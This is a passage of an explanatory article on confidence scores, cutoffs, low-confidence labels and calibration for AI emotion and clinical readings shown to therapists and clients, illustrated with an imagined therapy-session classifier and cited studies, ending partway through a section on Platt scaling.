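# Confidence cutoffs and uncertainty labels for AI readings shown to clinicians and clients

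## What confidence scores, cutoffs and low-confidence labels are

Some AI systems classify a person's emotion, symptoms or diagnosis and show the result to a clinician or to the person concerned. Each result, such as "sad" or "signs of depression", is a *reading*. Many systems attach a *confidence score* to the reading, a number from 0 to 1 that looks like the chance that the reading is right but may not equal it. The designers pick a *cutoff*, a minimum score such as 0.70. Readings that reach the cutoff appear as usual. When a reading falls short, the system either withholds it, which is called *abstention*, or shows it with a *low-confidence label*, such as the word "uncertain", a paler colour or a question mark.

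### One segment of a recorded session

A classifier for recorded therapy sessions might split the client's speech into segments of about twenty seconds and label each one as sad, afraid, angry, happy or neutral. The therapist would see these readings on a timeline after the session, and the client would see the same timeline later at home.

In segment 31 the client talks about her late father's house, which the family has just sold. Her voice is flat and she pauses a lot. From the video, the sound and the transcript the classifier computes five class scores: sad 0.62, neutral 0.19, afraid 0.11, angry 0.06, happy 0.02. The highest belongs to "sad", so "sad" becomes the reading and 0.62 its confidence score. Since 0.62 is below 0.70, the therapist sees either a gap in the timeline or the word "sad" in grey with a question mark. (The other four scores disappear in both designs, although a therapist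 might like to know that the runner-up was "neutral" and not "angry".)

In segment 32, the client laughs while describing how her brother nearly drove them both into a lorry. "Happy" scores 0.81, which passes the cutoff, so it appears without a low-confidence label. Later she says she had been terrified. A person's own account may not settle what they felt, but if hers does, the reading was wrong and the screen showed no warning.

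*Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Contextual Analysis in Therapy Sessions* (Jafri, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind. The system isolates the segments in which the patient speaks and runs pretrained models on the words and the audio for a first guess at the emotion. It then gives those guesses, the transcript, the preceding conversation and the video clip to a language model that can process video. For each segment, that model returns an emotion, an explanation, a list of observations and a confidence estimate. The system combines these outputs into a timeline for the therapist. The paper's results so far are preliminary.

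The cutoff rule is much older than these systems. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace it to work by Chow in 1957 and El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. In their notation, a classifier *h* picks a class for an input *x*, and a selection function *g* gives the input a score. The system outputs *h(x)* if the score is at least τ and abstains otherwise. For the session classifier, *g* is the highest class score and τ is 0.70. The highest class score is a popular choice of *g*, but the definition does not require it. Some developers reverse the scale, so readers need to know whether a high score means high or low confidence. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, a higher score means that the prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the system accepts predictions that score at or below the threshold.

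Two quantities describe what a cutoff does to a set of readings. *Coverage* is the share of all readings that pass, and *selective error* is the share of passing readings that are wrong. Suppose the session has 200 segments, with one reading for each. 120 readings pass, of which 18 are wrong, and 80 fall short, of which 36 are wrong. Coverage is then 120/200, or 60 percent, and selective error is 18/120, or 15 percent. Across all 200 readings, 54 are wrong, or 27 percent. The passing readings therefore have a lower error rate than the full set, but the therapist either never saw 44 correct readings or saw them in grey. If the cutoff is so high that nothing passes, selective error is zero divided by zero. *ShiftGuard* leaves the value undefined in that case instead of setting it to zero, which seems right because a zero would make a system that shows nothing look perfectly accurate.

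Canvas Dx, a device that helps clinicians diagnose autism in young children, combines questionnaires from a caregiver, a video analyst and a clinician. It returns "positive", "negative" or, when the answers do not support a firm prediction, "indeterminate". *An analysis of the real world performance* (2025) covers the first 254 prescriptions after the device reached the market. Its coverage, the share that got a determinate result, was 63.0 percent. Positive results were right 92.4 percent of the time and negative results 97.6 percent. These accuracy figures exclude the other 37 percent of children, for whom clinicians had to decide without a prediction from the device.

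### Where the number comes from

A neural network that classifies first computes one raw output per class. Raw outputs can have any size, negative numbers included, and their sum means nothing. The softmax function converts them into positive scores that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw output for class *k*, and *e* is about 2.718. One raises *e* to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the total. With three classes:

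| Class | Raw output | *e* to that power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Angry | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

"Sad" has the highest score, 0.67, which is just below a cutoff of 0.70. If every raw output doubles, from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, the order of the classes stays the same, but the score for "sad" rises to 0.87, well above the cutoff. The size of a network's raw outputs depends partly on how its developers trained it, so a softmax score has the form of a probability without necessarily being one. Only a comparison with actual results, called a *calibration* check, can show whether readings scored 0.70 are right 70 percent of the time.

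Softmax scores add up to 1 even when none of the classes matches what the client feels. If she is ashamed and "ashamed" is not one of the five classes, another class may still get a high score. The highest score must be at least 0.20 with five classes and at least 0.50 with two, so a cutoff of 0.70 is much closer to the minimum in a yes-or-no system than in the session classifier.

A language model has no fixed set of emotion classes, so a developer who wants to use it as a classifier puts the transcript into a prompt, lists the five emotions and asks for one of them. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the confidence score can be the *token probability*, the probability the model assigned to the word "sad" when producing it. The prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "85%", which researchers call *verbalized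 confidence*. Developers can also run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. With four runs, a cutoff of 0.70 means that at least three must match.

These methods measure different things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its verbalized confidence is not, or the reverse. The paper treats behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer as a separate signal, and notes that users mostly go by what the model writes. A therapist who sees "confidence 0.85" from the session classifier will therefore find it hard to interpret unless the makers disclose which method produced it.

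Verbalized confidence, which a model reports as a number in its answer, can take so few values that a cutoff cannot be finely adjusted. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, label film-review sentences as positive or negative and give its confidence. It used only eight different values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95 percent. None fell between 75 and 85 percent, so moving a cutoff from 76 to 84 percent would have changed nothing. One cutoff rejected 23.6 percent of the predictions and left the rest 97.9 percent accurate. The next available cutoff raised accuracy above 98 percent but rejected 39.7 percent. The researchers could reduce this jump by weighting each digit of the stated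 number by its token probability, but the interfaces to several widely used commercial models, including OpenAI's and Claude, do not return token probabilities.

The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers that five open models had given to general-knowledge and exam questions and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and its probability. These exact figures come from question answering and shouldn't be applied to emotion readings. But if a developer rewrites a prompt and keeps the cutoff at 0.70, a quite different share of readings may pass.

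A single score also doesn't show how much it would vary with different training data. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, trained 1,000 models on random resamples of one heart-disease dataset and compared their risk estimates for two patients. The mean risks were fairly close, at 55 and 65 percent, but the standard deviations were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. The second patient's estimate therefore depended about twice as much on which records were in the training data. A cutoff based only on the mean would not reflect that difference.

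### A confidence cutoff is not a decision threshold

Many clinical systems compute a single risk score and use a *decision threshold* to turn it into "yes" or "no". The confidence cutoff instead determines whether the user sees that answer as usual. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

A screening tool might give a client a depression risk of 0.30. Its makers consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so they set the decision threshold at 0.25, and the tool reports "signs of depression". If the score is well calibrated, that reading is wrong seven times in ten, which may be reasonable when a "yes" leads only to a conversation. A second tool with the same risk score might instead report whichever answer is more probable. It would show "no signs of depression" with a confidence of 0.70, which just passes the confidence cutoff. A therapist who sees only the words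 cannot tell why the same estimate produced opposite readings.

Decision thresholds can also differ from one emotion to the next. In *From Patient Emotion Recognition to Provider Understanding* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Boston University trained a model on 1,482 counselling interactions to detect any of 25 emotion categories. Because several emotions can be present at once, the model scores each one separately with a sigmoid function. The scores need not sum to 1, so "sad" could get 0.80 and "anxious" 0.75. For each emotion, the researchers chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that gave the best F1 on validation data. F1 is a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Average F1 across the emotions was 0.74 with the tuned thresholds and 0.13 lower without them. However, an emotion with a threshold of 0.2 would count as present even at a score too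 low to call confident. The researchers intend the framework for research, not patient care. In patient care, a screen that listed such emotions would need a separate rule for marking the ones with low scores.

Canvas Dx combines the two functions by setting two thresholds on one score. It gives a positive result for scores above the upper threshold, a negative result for scores below the lower one, and an indeterminate result for scores in between. This fits the common idea that a risk near 0.5 is uncertain, although the two thresholds need not be equally far from 0.5.

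### Systems that produce such readings

Canvas Dx is a regulated product. In April 2025, the US regulator found it substantially equivalent to an already marketed device (FDA, 2025). Tools that read emotions in therapy are mostly at an earlier stage. SessionBuddie's *AI session intelligence for clinicians*, an undated vendor page, advertises live probabilities for seven emotions, based on the client's face. Johnston (2026) reported in *A growing number of therapists are using AI to record sessions* that the recordings such tools need are becoming more common, though the therapists in that report use AI mainly to write notes.

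*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, 2026) used language models to rate negative emotion and other qualities in 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 sessions. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026) gave whole sessions a sentiment score. In 751 online sessions, the client's score correlated at -0.31 with a standard distress questionnaire, according to Sentio University's *New Sentio Collaboration Study*. The association is real but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in distress. Because it also concerns whole sessions, it would not justify much faith in the reading for segment 31.

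On the client's side, *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa project that uses heart rate, tone of voice and text to detect distress and offer support without being asked. *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos* (Keinert et al., 2025) presents a model built for psychotherapy apps. Its accuracy ranged from 59.0 to 90.0 percent, compared with 87.4 to 99.8 percent for trained human observers on the same videos.

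Most emotion recognisers were trained on acted performances, crowd-sourced recordings or laboratory conversations. Hallmen, Funk and colleagues (2026), who worked with 106 real therapy sessions, point out in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* that patients often express emotion faintly or suppress it. A confidence score that was reliable for actors may therefore be unreliable for clients.

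### Over-trust, under-trust and the assumption behind a cutoff

*Over-trust* is following a reading when it is wrong. The therapist over-trusts the incorrect "happy" reading for segment 32 if she writes "recalled the near-accident cheerfully" in her notes because of it. *Under-trust* is rejecting a reading when it is right. If the client really was sad in segment 31, the therapist under-trusts the "sad" reading when she dismisses it because it is grey. If the system withholds a correct reading, she has nothing to reject but still loses the information.

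Researchers usually use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe what people do, and "trust" to describe an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that someone may think little of a system and still have to use it, or think highly of it and accept its mistakes. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether a label worked. Their review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, but 20 of those tested novices, so even these better measurements provide little evidence about experienced clinicians.

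*Automation bias* leads people to over-trust automated systems. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies to psychological practice. A psychologist makes a *commission error* by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an *omission error* by failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

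Hiding weak readings could lead to omission errors, in which people miss something because the system didn't flag it. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors when decision support failed to raise an alert than when they had no decision support. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the prescription had no errors. A therapist could similarly take a gap in the timeline to mean that nothing much happened in segment 31. Prescribing alerts are very different from emotion timelines, so the finding may not apply, and an explicit "no reading: too uncertain" label might prevent the mistake.

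The case for a cutoff rests on the assumption that hiding or flagging weak readings makes people rely on the system only when it is right. Kompa and colleagues argue that medical models should be able to answer "I don't know", because clinicians would then know when a model is confident. For that knowledge to help, wrong readings must mostly score lower than right ones, and the cutoff must separate them reasonably well. The therapist must also notice the label, understand it and look harder at the segment, without dismissing every grey reading. She must stay alert to unlabelled readings too, because in the session of 200 segments, 18 wrong readings passed the cutoff and looked the same as the 102 right ones.

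## Deciding what an emotional or clinical reading can be right about

Counting 18 of the 120 passing readings as wrong requires an existing list of right answers, which developers call *reference labels*. They use these labels to train a classifier and then to check its readings. For the laughing client in segment 32, the reading "happy, 0.81" would probably match a label chosen by observers, but it would be wrong if the label came from her own account of having been terrified.

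The meaning of a confidence score depends on the same choice. Even a well-calibrated score is only the chance that the reading matches the kind of label the developers used. If they used observers' labels, "sad, 0.70" means that observers would probably choose "sad", but the chance that the client feels sad could be higher or lower. Raising the cutoff to 0.90 would select segments where observers are more likely to agree with the system, but the client may be no more likely to agree.

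### What 0.70 means under five kinds of label

| Reference label | What a calibrated 0.70 predicts | Why it may miss what the client feels |
|---|---|---|
| Acted expression | Someone probably told this person to act sad | Actors need not feel what they show |
| Majority vote of observers | Most of a panel would probably choose "sad" | Observers judge from the outside |
| Self-report | The client would probably say she felt sad | She may misremember or lack the words |
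| Questionnaire score | Her answers would probably reach a set total | The total usually covers days or weeks |
| Clinical interview | A trained interviewer would probably give the diagnosis | A diagnosis does not describe a moment |

The smartphone study by Keinert and colleagues used acted labels, meaning that each video was labeled with the emotion the person had been told to convey. The 63 participants, mostly students, filmed themselves conveying emotions from a set of 16. They followed instructions for the face and body and spoke a fixed German sentence for each emotion. On 3,018 muted test videos, the model picked the right one of the 16 emotions 54.2 percent of the time, and three trained psychology students averaged 85.9 percent. When the choice was only between positive and negative, the model was right 92.2 percent of the time and the psychology students 91.1 percent.

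The study's range of 59.0 to 90.0 percent for single emotions looks better than 54.2 percent because it uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of disgust videos, for example, that the model identifies and the share of other videos that it correctly rules out. A model that never answered "disgust" would still score 50 percent, so 59.0 percent for disgust is poor. The students' lead may also be partly an artefact, since they could have lip-read the fixed sentences. Even a perfect model would only identify which instruction a person was following.

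In real therapy, whether a system appears to work can depend on whose ratings it is compared with. Terhürne, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and application of the Non-Verbal Behavior Analyzer*, built a model from trained coders' continuous ratings of patients in therapy videos. On new patients, its output correlated with the coders' ratings at 0.37 for how positive the patient seemed and 0.44 for how aroused. The researchers then averaged the output over each of 128 sessions and compared it with ratings that patients and therapists made at the end of the session. The averages did not correlate significantly with patients' ratings of their own emotions, but correlated weakly, at about 0.2, with therapists' ratings of the patients' sadness, shame and anxiety.

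In the same study, more negative faces went with higher anxiety scores on a symptom questionnaire but did not predict depression scores. A developer could therefore find some support for reading "signs of anxiety" from a face model's output, but none for reading "signs of depression" from the same output. Similarly, in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, session sentiment correlated more strongly with the symptom part of a distress questionnaire (-0.34) than with the part on social roles (-0.19).

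### Observers' labels against speakers' own reports

Most large emotion datasets contain only observers' labels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on such labels can predict the emotions speakers report in themselves. They trained audio and text models on MSP-Podcast, a corpus of podcast speech rated by observers, and tested the models on two corpora with both observers' ratings and self-reports. MuSE contains 273 unacted monologues, and the speakers rated themselves right after each one. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and its speakers rated 2,411 short segments later, while watching their own recordings.

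The models predicted *valence*, which runs from negative to positive, and *activation*, which runs from calm to excited. The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient. It is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, and unlike an ordinary correlation it falls if one set is consistently too high. These are the results for the audio model, with the agreement between the human observers and the speakers in the last column:

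| Corpus | Dimension | Model and observers | Model and speakers | Observers and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | Activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | -0.04 |
| MuSE | Valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| IEMOCAP | Activation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| IEMOCAP | Valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

On MuSE, the model's activation ratings agreed moderately with observers' ratings but not at all with the speakers' own. The observers didn't agree with the speakers either, so a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would also have failed to match the speakers'. Text models did better on valence, scoring 0.62 to 0.64 against observers but about 0.31 against the speakers. IEMOCAP's figures are probably higher in part because its speakers rated themselves while watching a recording, which put them partly in an observer's position.

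Personally significant content was an exception. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored each sample from 1 to 5 for how much it mattered to the speaker. At level 5, its valence predictions agreed with the speakers' reports at 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, agreement was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. This is encouraging for therapy, where much of the talk is personally significant. But no clinician or speaker scored the significance, neither corpus contains therapy, and the exception covers only valence. "Sad" and "afraid" are both negative and differ largely in activation, so a system could be right that a client feels bad but unreliable about whether she is sad or afraid.

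Written text has the same problem. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Six other people and five language models also labelled each post. The researchers compared the majority vote of each group with the writer's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models mostly did better than the human annotators, and newer models might do better still. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than others, which suggests that observer labels depend on whom the developers hire.

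### What a majority vote discards

Suppose ten people watch a clip of a client, and six label it "sad" and four label it "neutral". If the developers store only "sad", the clip looks the same as one on which all ten agreed.

During training, the model pays a penalty for each clip, usually the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the stored label. If it can also see the votes, the penalty can weight both answers by their share:

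$$L_{\text{majority}} = -\ln p \qquad\qquad L_{\text{votes}} = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the score for "sad", and "neutral" gets the rest.

| Score for "sad" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

When a model is trained on the majority label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the score approaches 1, so the model learns to move toward certainty about a clip that divided the raters. Training on the raters' votes instead makes the penalty smallest at 0.60.

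A real model sees many similar clips, which limits how much majority labels can inflate its scores. Suppose each rater has a 60 percent chance of choosing "sad" for every clip of this kind. Some panels of ten will have a majority for "neutral" by chance. If the developers drop the ties, about 79 percent of the remaining clips get the label "sad". A model that learns this perfectly will score such clips at 0.79 and pass a calibration check against the stored labels. Yet a single observer would agree with the reading only 60 percent of the time. The score passes a cutoff of 0.70 because it predicts the majority label of a panel. With panels of a hundred, the score would be about 0.98.

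Human raters often disagree about which emotion a speaker is expressing. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that IEMOCAP's raters agreed fully on only about 20 percent of utterances and that nearly 25 percent had no clear majority. When the researchers tested an existing audio classifier only on utterances with high agreement, its F1 rose from 0.332 to 0.496. A developer who removes contested clips from the test set will therefore report better results than a therapist should expect.

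Agreement between several classifiers isn't a safe substitute for agreement between people. Larsen and colleagues ran separate text, audio and face models on the same utterances, and all three produced the same label only 4.18 percent of the time. In one of these cases, the speaker says, "It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" and gives an exaggerated smile. All three models labeled the utterance as happiness, while the human raters had labeled it as anger or frustration.

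### Training on all the ratings

The obvious remedy is to keep the votes and train on them, a method known as *label distribution learning*. The model then learns to output 0.6 and 0.4 for the divided clip, and a cutoff of 0.70 flags it. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) tested this on FERPlus, a set of face images with ten votes each. The rank correlation between the model's uncertainty about a face and the raters' disagreement over it was 0.671.

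Five models trained on majority labels did almost as well when the researchers combined them, with a rank correlation of 0.657. But a rank correlation checks only the order of the scores, so this result doesn't show whether the scores themselves are accurate. Majority training can rank contested faces below clear ones and still give a face with a 6-to-4 vote a score of 0.79. A fixed cutoff of 0.70 depends on the actual score, so the better reason to keep the votes is that the score then means the share of observers who would choose that emotion.

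Another option is to model each rater separately. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) describes a speech model with one output per rater, each trained on that rater's own scores. This could preserve disagreements, such as when one rater hears tension and another hears excitement, but it still models only the observers and not the client.

Language models that have had no training on such votes do not seem to reproduce the disagreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,000 comments from GoEmotions 40 times each. GoEmotions is a collection of Reddit comments with three to five raters each, and all raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6 percent of the comments. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of the human ratings at only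 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on the dataset. So if a developer builds the session classifier on a language model and counts how often repeated answers match, the count is a weak indicator of whether people would disagree.

### Uncertainty that more data could reduce, and ambiguity that it could not

A low confidence score can have two causes. People may read the client's expression differently, or the recording may be unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because she has a strong accent or the camera is badly placed. More recordings of people with her accent could fix the second problem, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty. If observers split 6 to 4 on an expression, ten thousand more votes would only confirm the split, and researchers call this remaining ambiguity *aleatoric* uncertainty.

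Inoshita and Ueno separated the two by comparing their five models, which they had trained with different random starts. The method uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of scores is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if two classes share it equally. With *K* models, the decomposition is

$$H_{\text{total}} = H(\bar p), \qquad H_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H_{\text{epistemic}} = H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

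where $p_k$ holds the scores of model *k* and $\bar p$ is their average.

Suppose two models both give one segment "sad" 0.50 and "neutral" 0.50. The average for each label is 0.50, and the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For another segment, one model gives "sad" 0.98 and the other gives "neutral" 0.98. The average and total entropy are the same as before, but now only 0.14 bits are aleatoric and 0.86 are epistemic. The models assign high probability to different labels because the training data did not determine which label to predict.

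Two readings can both have a confidence of 0.50, one because observers would be split on the client's emotion and the other because the recording is unfamiliar to the system. A cutoff of 0.70 turns both readings grey, but the therapist would want to treat them differently. In the first case, "sad or neutral" is useful information about how the client comes across. In the second, the reading deserves little attention and the system should perhaps withhold it.

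In practice the separation is far from complete. Inoshita and Ueno's epistemic measure also rose with rater disagreement, at a rank correlation of 0.586. They then mixed clean face images with blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones and set each method to reject 70 percent of the damaged images. The epistemic measure kept only 18.0 percent of the ambiguous but clean faces, all of which it should have kept, and a single confidence score kept 9.8 percent. The single score was slightly better at stopping wrong readings, and it needs one model instead of five. Running five models makes sense only if the screen will show a different message for each cause of uncertainty.

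The ambiguity is "irreducible" only in the sense that more votes on the same clip, under the same instructions, cannot remove it. More context might help. Observers who had heard the previous ten minutes could agree about an expression that divided them in a short clip, and the therapist can ask the client what she felt.

### Whether the client should have the last word

If the therapist asks and the client's answer contradicts the reading, someone has to decide which one counts. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that the client's answer should, a position called *affective sovereignty*. According to Inoshita, R. S. Kim defended this position as an ethical commitment in an earlier paper and designed software to enforce it. Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement, which would make it hold however good the classifiers become.

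Inoshita defines the meaning of an expression as the distribution of labels that people from some population would give it under fixed instructions. A few votes on a single clip can't reveal that distribution. If five raters choose "confused" twice, "disappointed" twice and "neutral" once from a list of more than twenty emotions, people in general may be evenly divided, or most may favour one emotion and these five votes happened not to reflect that. On average, small samples also make opinion look less divided than it is. A classifier that answers "confused" with high confidence doesn't settle which is true. Inoshita also argues that nobody should treat a system's output as the final word on a quantity the system can't recover. Someone has to have the final word, and it should be the client, who knows her own history, goals and situation best. A wrong label could also distort how she understands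 herself, especially if she defers to readings.

The argument's weak point is that it defines the unrecoverable quantity as a fact about what observers would say, and the client has no special knowledge of that. Her authority therefore rests on her knowledge of the context, and Inoshita acknowledges that this step needs its own premise. Inoshita also allows a system some authority when observers would hardly disagree with one another, so the argument protects the client least in cases where she may most need it. In segment 32, nearly everyone might choose "happy", and the client would still disagree. The plainer claim that she was there and the observers are guessing seems stronger than the one about measurement.

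Self-reports can also be wrong. Terhürne and colleagues note that patients usually rate their emotions after the event, so memory may alter the ratings, and that people with mental disorders often find it hard to perceive and judge their feelings. *Assessing the patient's affective perception of their psychotherapist* adds that some patients have difficulty identifying feelings or putting them into words, but still treats their conscious experience as crucial for choosing a treatment. Terhürne and colleagues doubt that patients' self-ratings can validate emotion models at all. Their own data do not settle this, because they trained their model on observers' ratings, and its readings would probably have differed from the patients' ratings whether the observers or the patients were mistaken.

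Inoshita's version of the client's authority allows for such errors. It requires a procedure by which she can correct or reject a reading, but does not claim that she is infallible. For "sad" this is a reasonable default, since no outside test of the feeling is clearly better than her own account. The therapist may still think she is avoiding something, and can say so without citing a score of 0.81 as proof.

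"Signs of depression" differs from "sad" because a diagnosis has written criteria, and someone can meet them without realising it. At the clinic where Terhürne and colleagues worked, trained independent clinicians held a structured interview before therapy began, and four senior clinicians reviewed the recording. At least 75 percent of them had to agree on a diagnosis. This gives a much firmer reference label than a few strangers' votes on a short clip, although the interview still relies heavily on what the patient says about herself. If she disputes "signs of depression", a new interview can test that reading, but no comparable test exists for "sad". A product that shows both readings needs a separate reference label for each, and a shared cutoff of 0.70 would hide that the two scores predict different things.

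## Checking whether a score of 0.70 means right 70 percent of the time

Once developers have chosen a reference label, they can check how often readings with a given score are right. They need *held-out* cases, which are recordings that weren't used to train the classifier. For therapy recordings, all of a client's segments should go in either the training data or the test data. If a client's segments are in both, the classifier has been trained on her voice and will probably do better on her than on someone new.

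### Sorting readings by score

The developers run the classifier on the held-out segments and mark each reading right or wrong. They then sort the readings into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its readings that are right. For the imagined session classifier, 1,000 segments might give these results:

| Score range | Readings | Mean score | Number right | Share right | Gap |
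|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 300 | 0.95 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 150 | 0.75 | 99 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 150 | 0.65 | 84 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Below 0.60 | 200 | 0.50 | 82 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.765 | 670 | 0.67 | |

Readings with scores between 0.70 and 0.80 have an average score of 0.75 but are right 66 percent of the time. The classifier is *overconfident* in this group and every other, meaning that it is right less often than its scores suggest. An *underconfident* classifier would be right more often than its scores suggest. Tang and Chen point out in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) that overconfidence leads users to accept errors with too little scrutiny, while underconfidence sends them cases that needed no review.

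A *reliability diagram* plots the same comparison, with each group's mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct readings on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, but all five points for this classifier lie below it. Of the 650 readings that pass a cutoff of 0.70, 146 are wrong, compared with about 80 if their scores were accurate.

Each point also has a margin of error. With 99 right out of 150, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 58 to 73 percent, which just excludes 75. If the group had only 15 readings, 10 of them right, the interval would run from 42 to 85 percent, too wide to show whether the true share differs from 75. Both intervals assume that the readings are independent. Thirty segments from one client are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A diagram is therefore hard to judge unless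 it gives the number of readings and clients behind each point.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of readings in group *m*, $N$ the total, $\text{acc}_m$ the share right and $\text{conf}_m$ the mean score. For the 1,000 segments:

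$$0.3(0.10) + 0.2(0.10) + 0.15(0.09) + 0.15(0.09) + 0.2(0.09) = 0.095$$

The scores are off by 9.5 percentage points on average. Zero would be perfect.

ECE is easy to compute, but readers can over-interpret it. It doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, and it can be low even if the scores near the cutoff are badly wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 readings fell between 0.70 and 0.80 and were right 45 percent of the time, that gap of 0.30 would add only 0.015 to the ECE. The result also depends on how many groups the developers use. Most papers use ten groups of equal width, but the number is arbitrary.

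Errors inside a group can cancel out too. Suppose that 100 of the 150 readings between 0.70 and 0.80 come from native speakers and 76 of those are right, while the other 50 come from people with a strong accent and 23 are right. The scores are accurate for the native speakers and about 0.29 too high for the people with a strong accent, but the table shows only a gap of 0.09. Developers have to draw a separate diagram for each set of clients to find this difference.

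In small samples, chance alone produces gaps between confidence scores and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 100 segments, 20 in each of the five groups, would typically have an ECE of about 0.07.

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if reading *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c_i$ is its confidence score. At a score of 0.95, the squared error is 0.0025 for a right reading and 0.9025 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. If every reading in the table had its group's mean score, the Brier score would be 0.204.

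Perfectly calibrated scores for the same five groups would lower the Brier score only to 0.195. The remaining 0.195 arises because each group contains both right and wrong readings, which adjusting the scores can't change. A lower Brier score may therefore mean that a system is better calibrated, more accurate or better at giving its wrong readings lower scores. Some papers use a version that sums the squared differences over all classes. With two classes it is exactly twice as large, so readers can't compare Brier scores between papers without checking the formula.

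### Repairing the scores

Developers can often correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the classifier. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw outputs by a number *T* before the softmax function turns them into scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 moves the scores closer together. With two classes, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The order of the classes stays the same, so no reading changes. Developers choose *T* on one set of held-out cases and test the result on another.

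*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. One common version works on the logarithm of the odds:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b)}}$$

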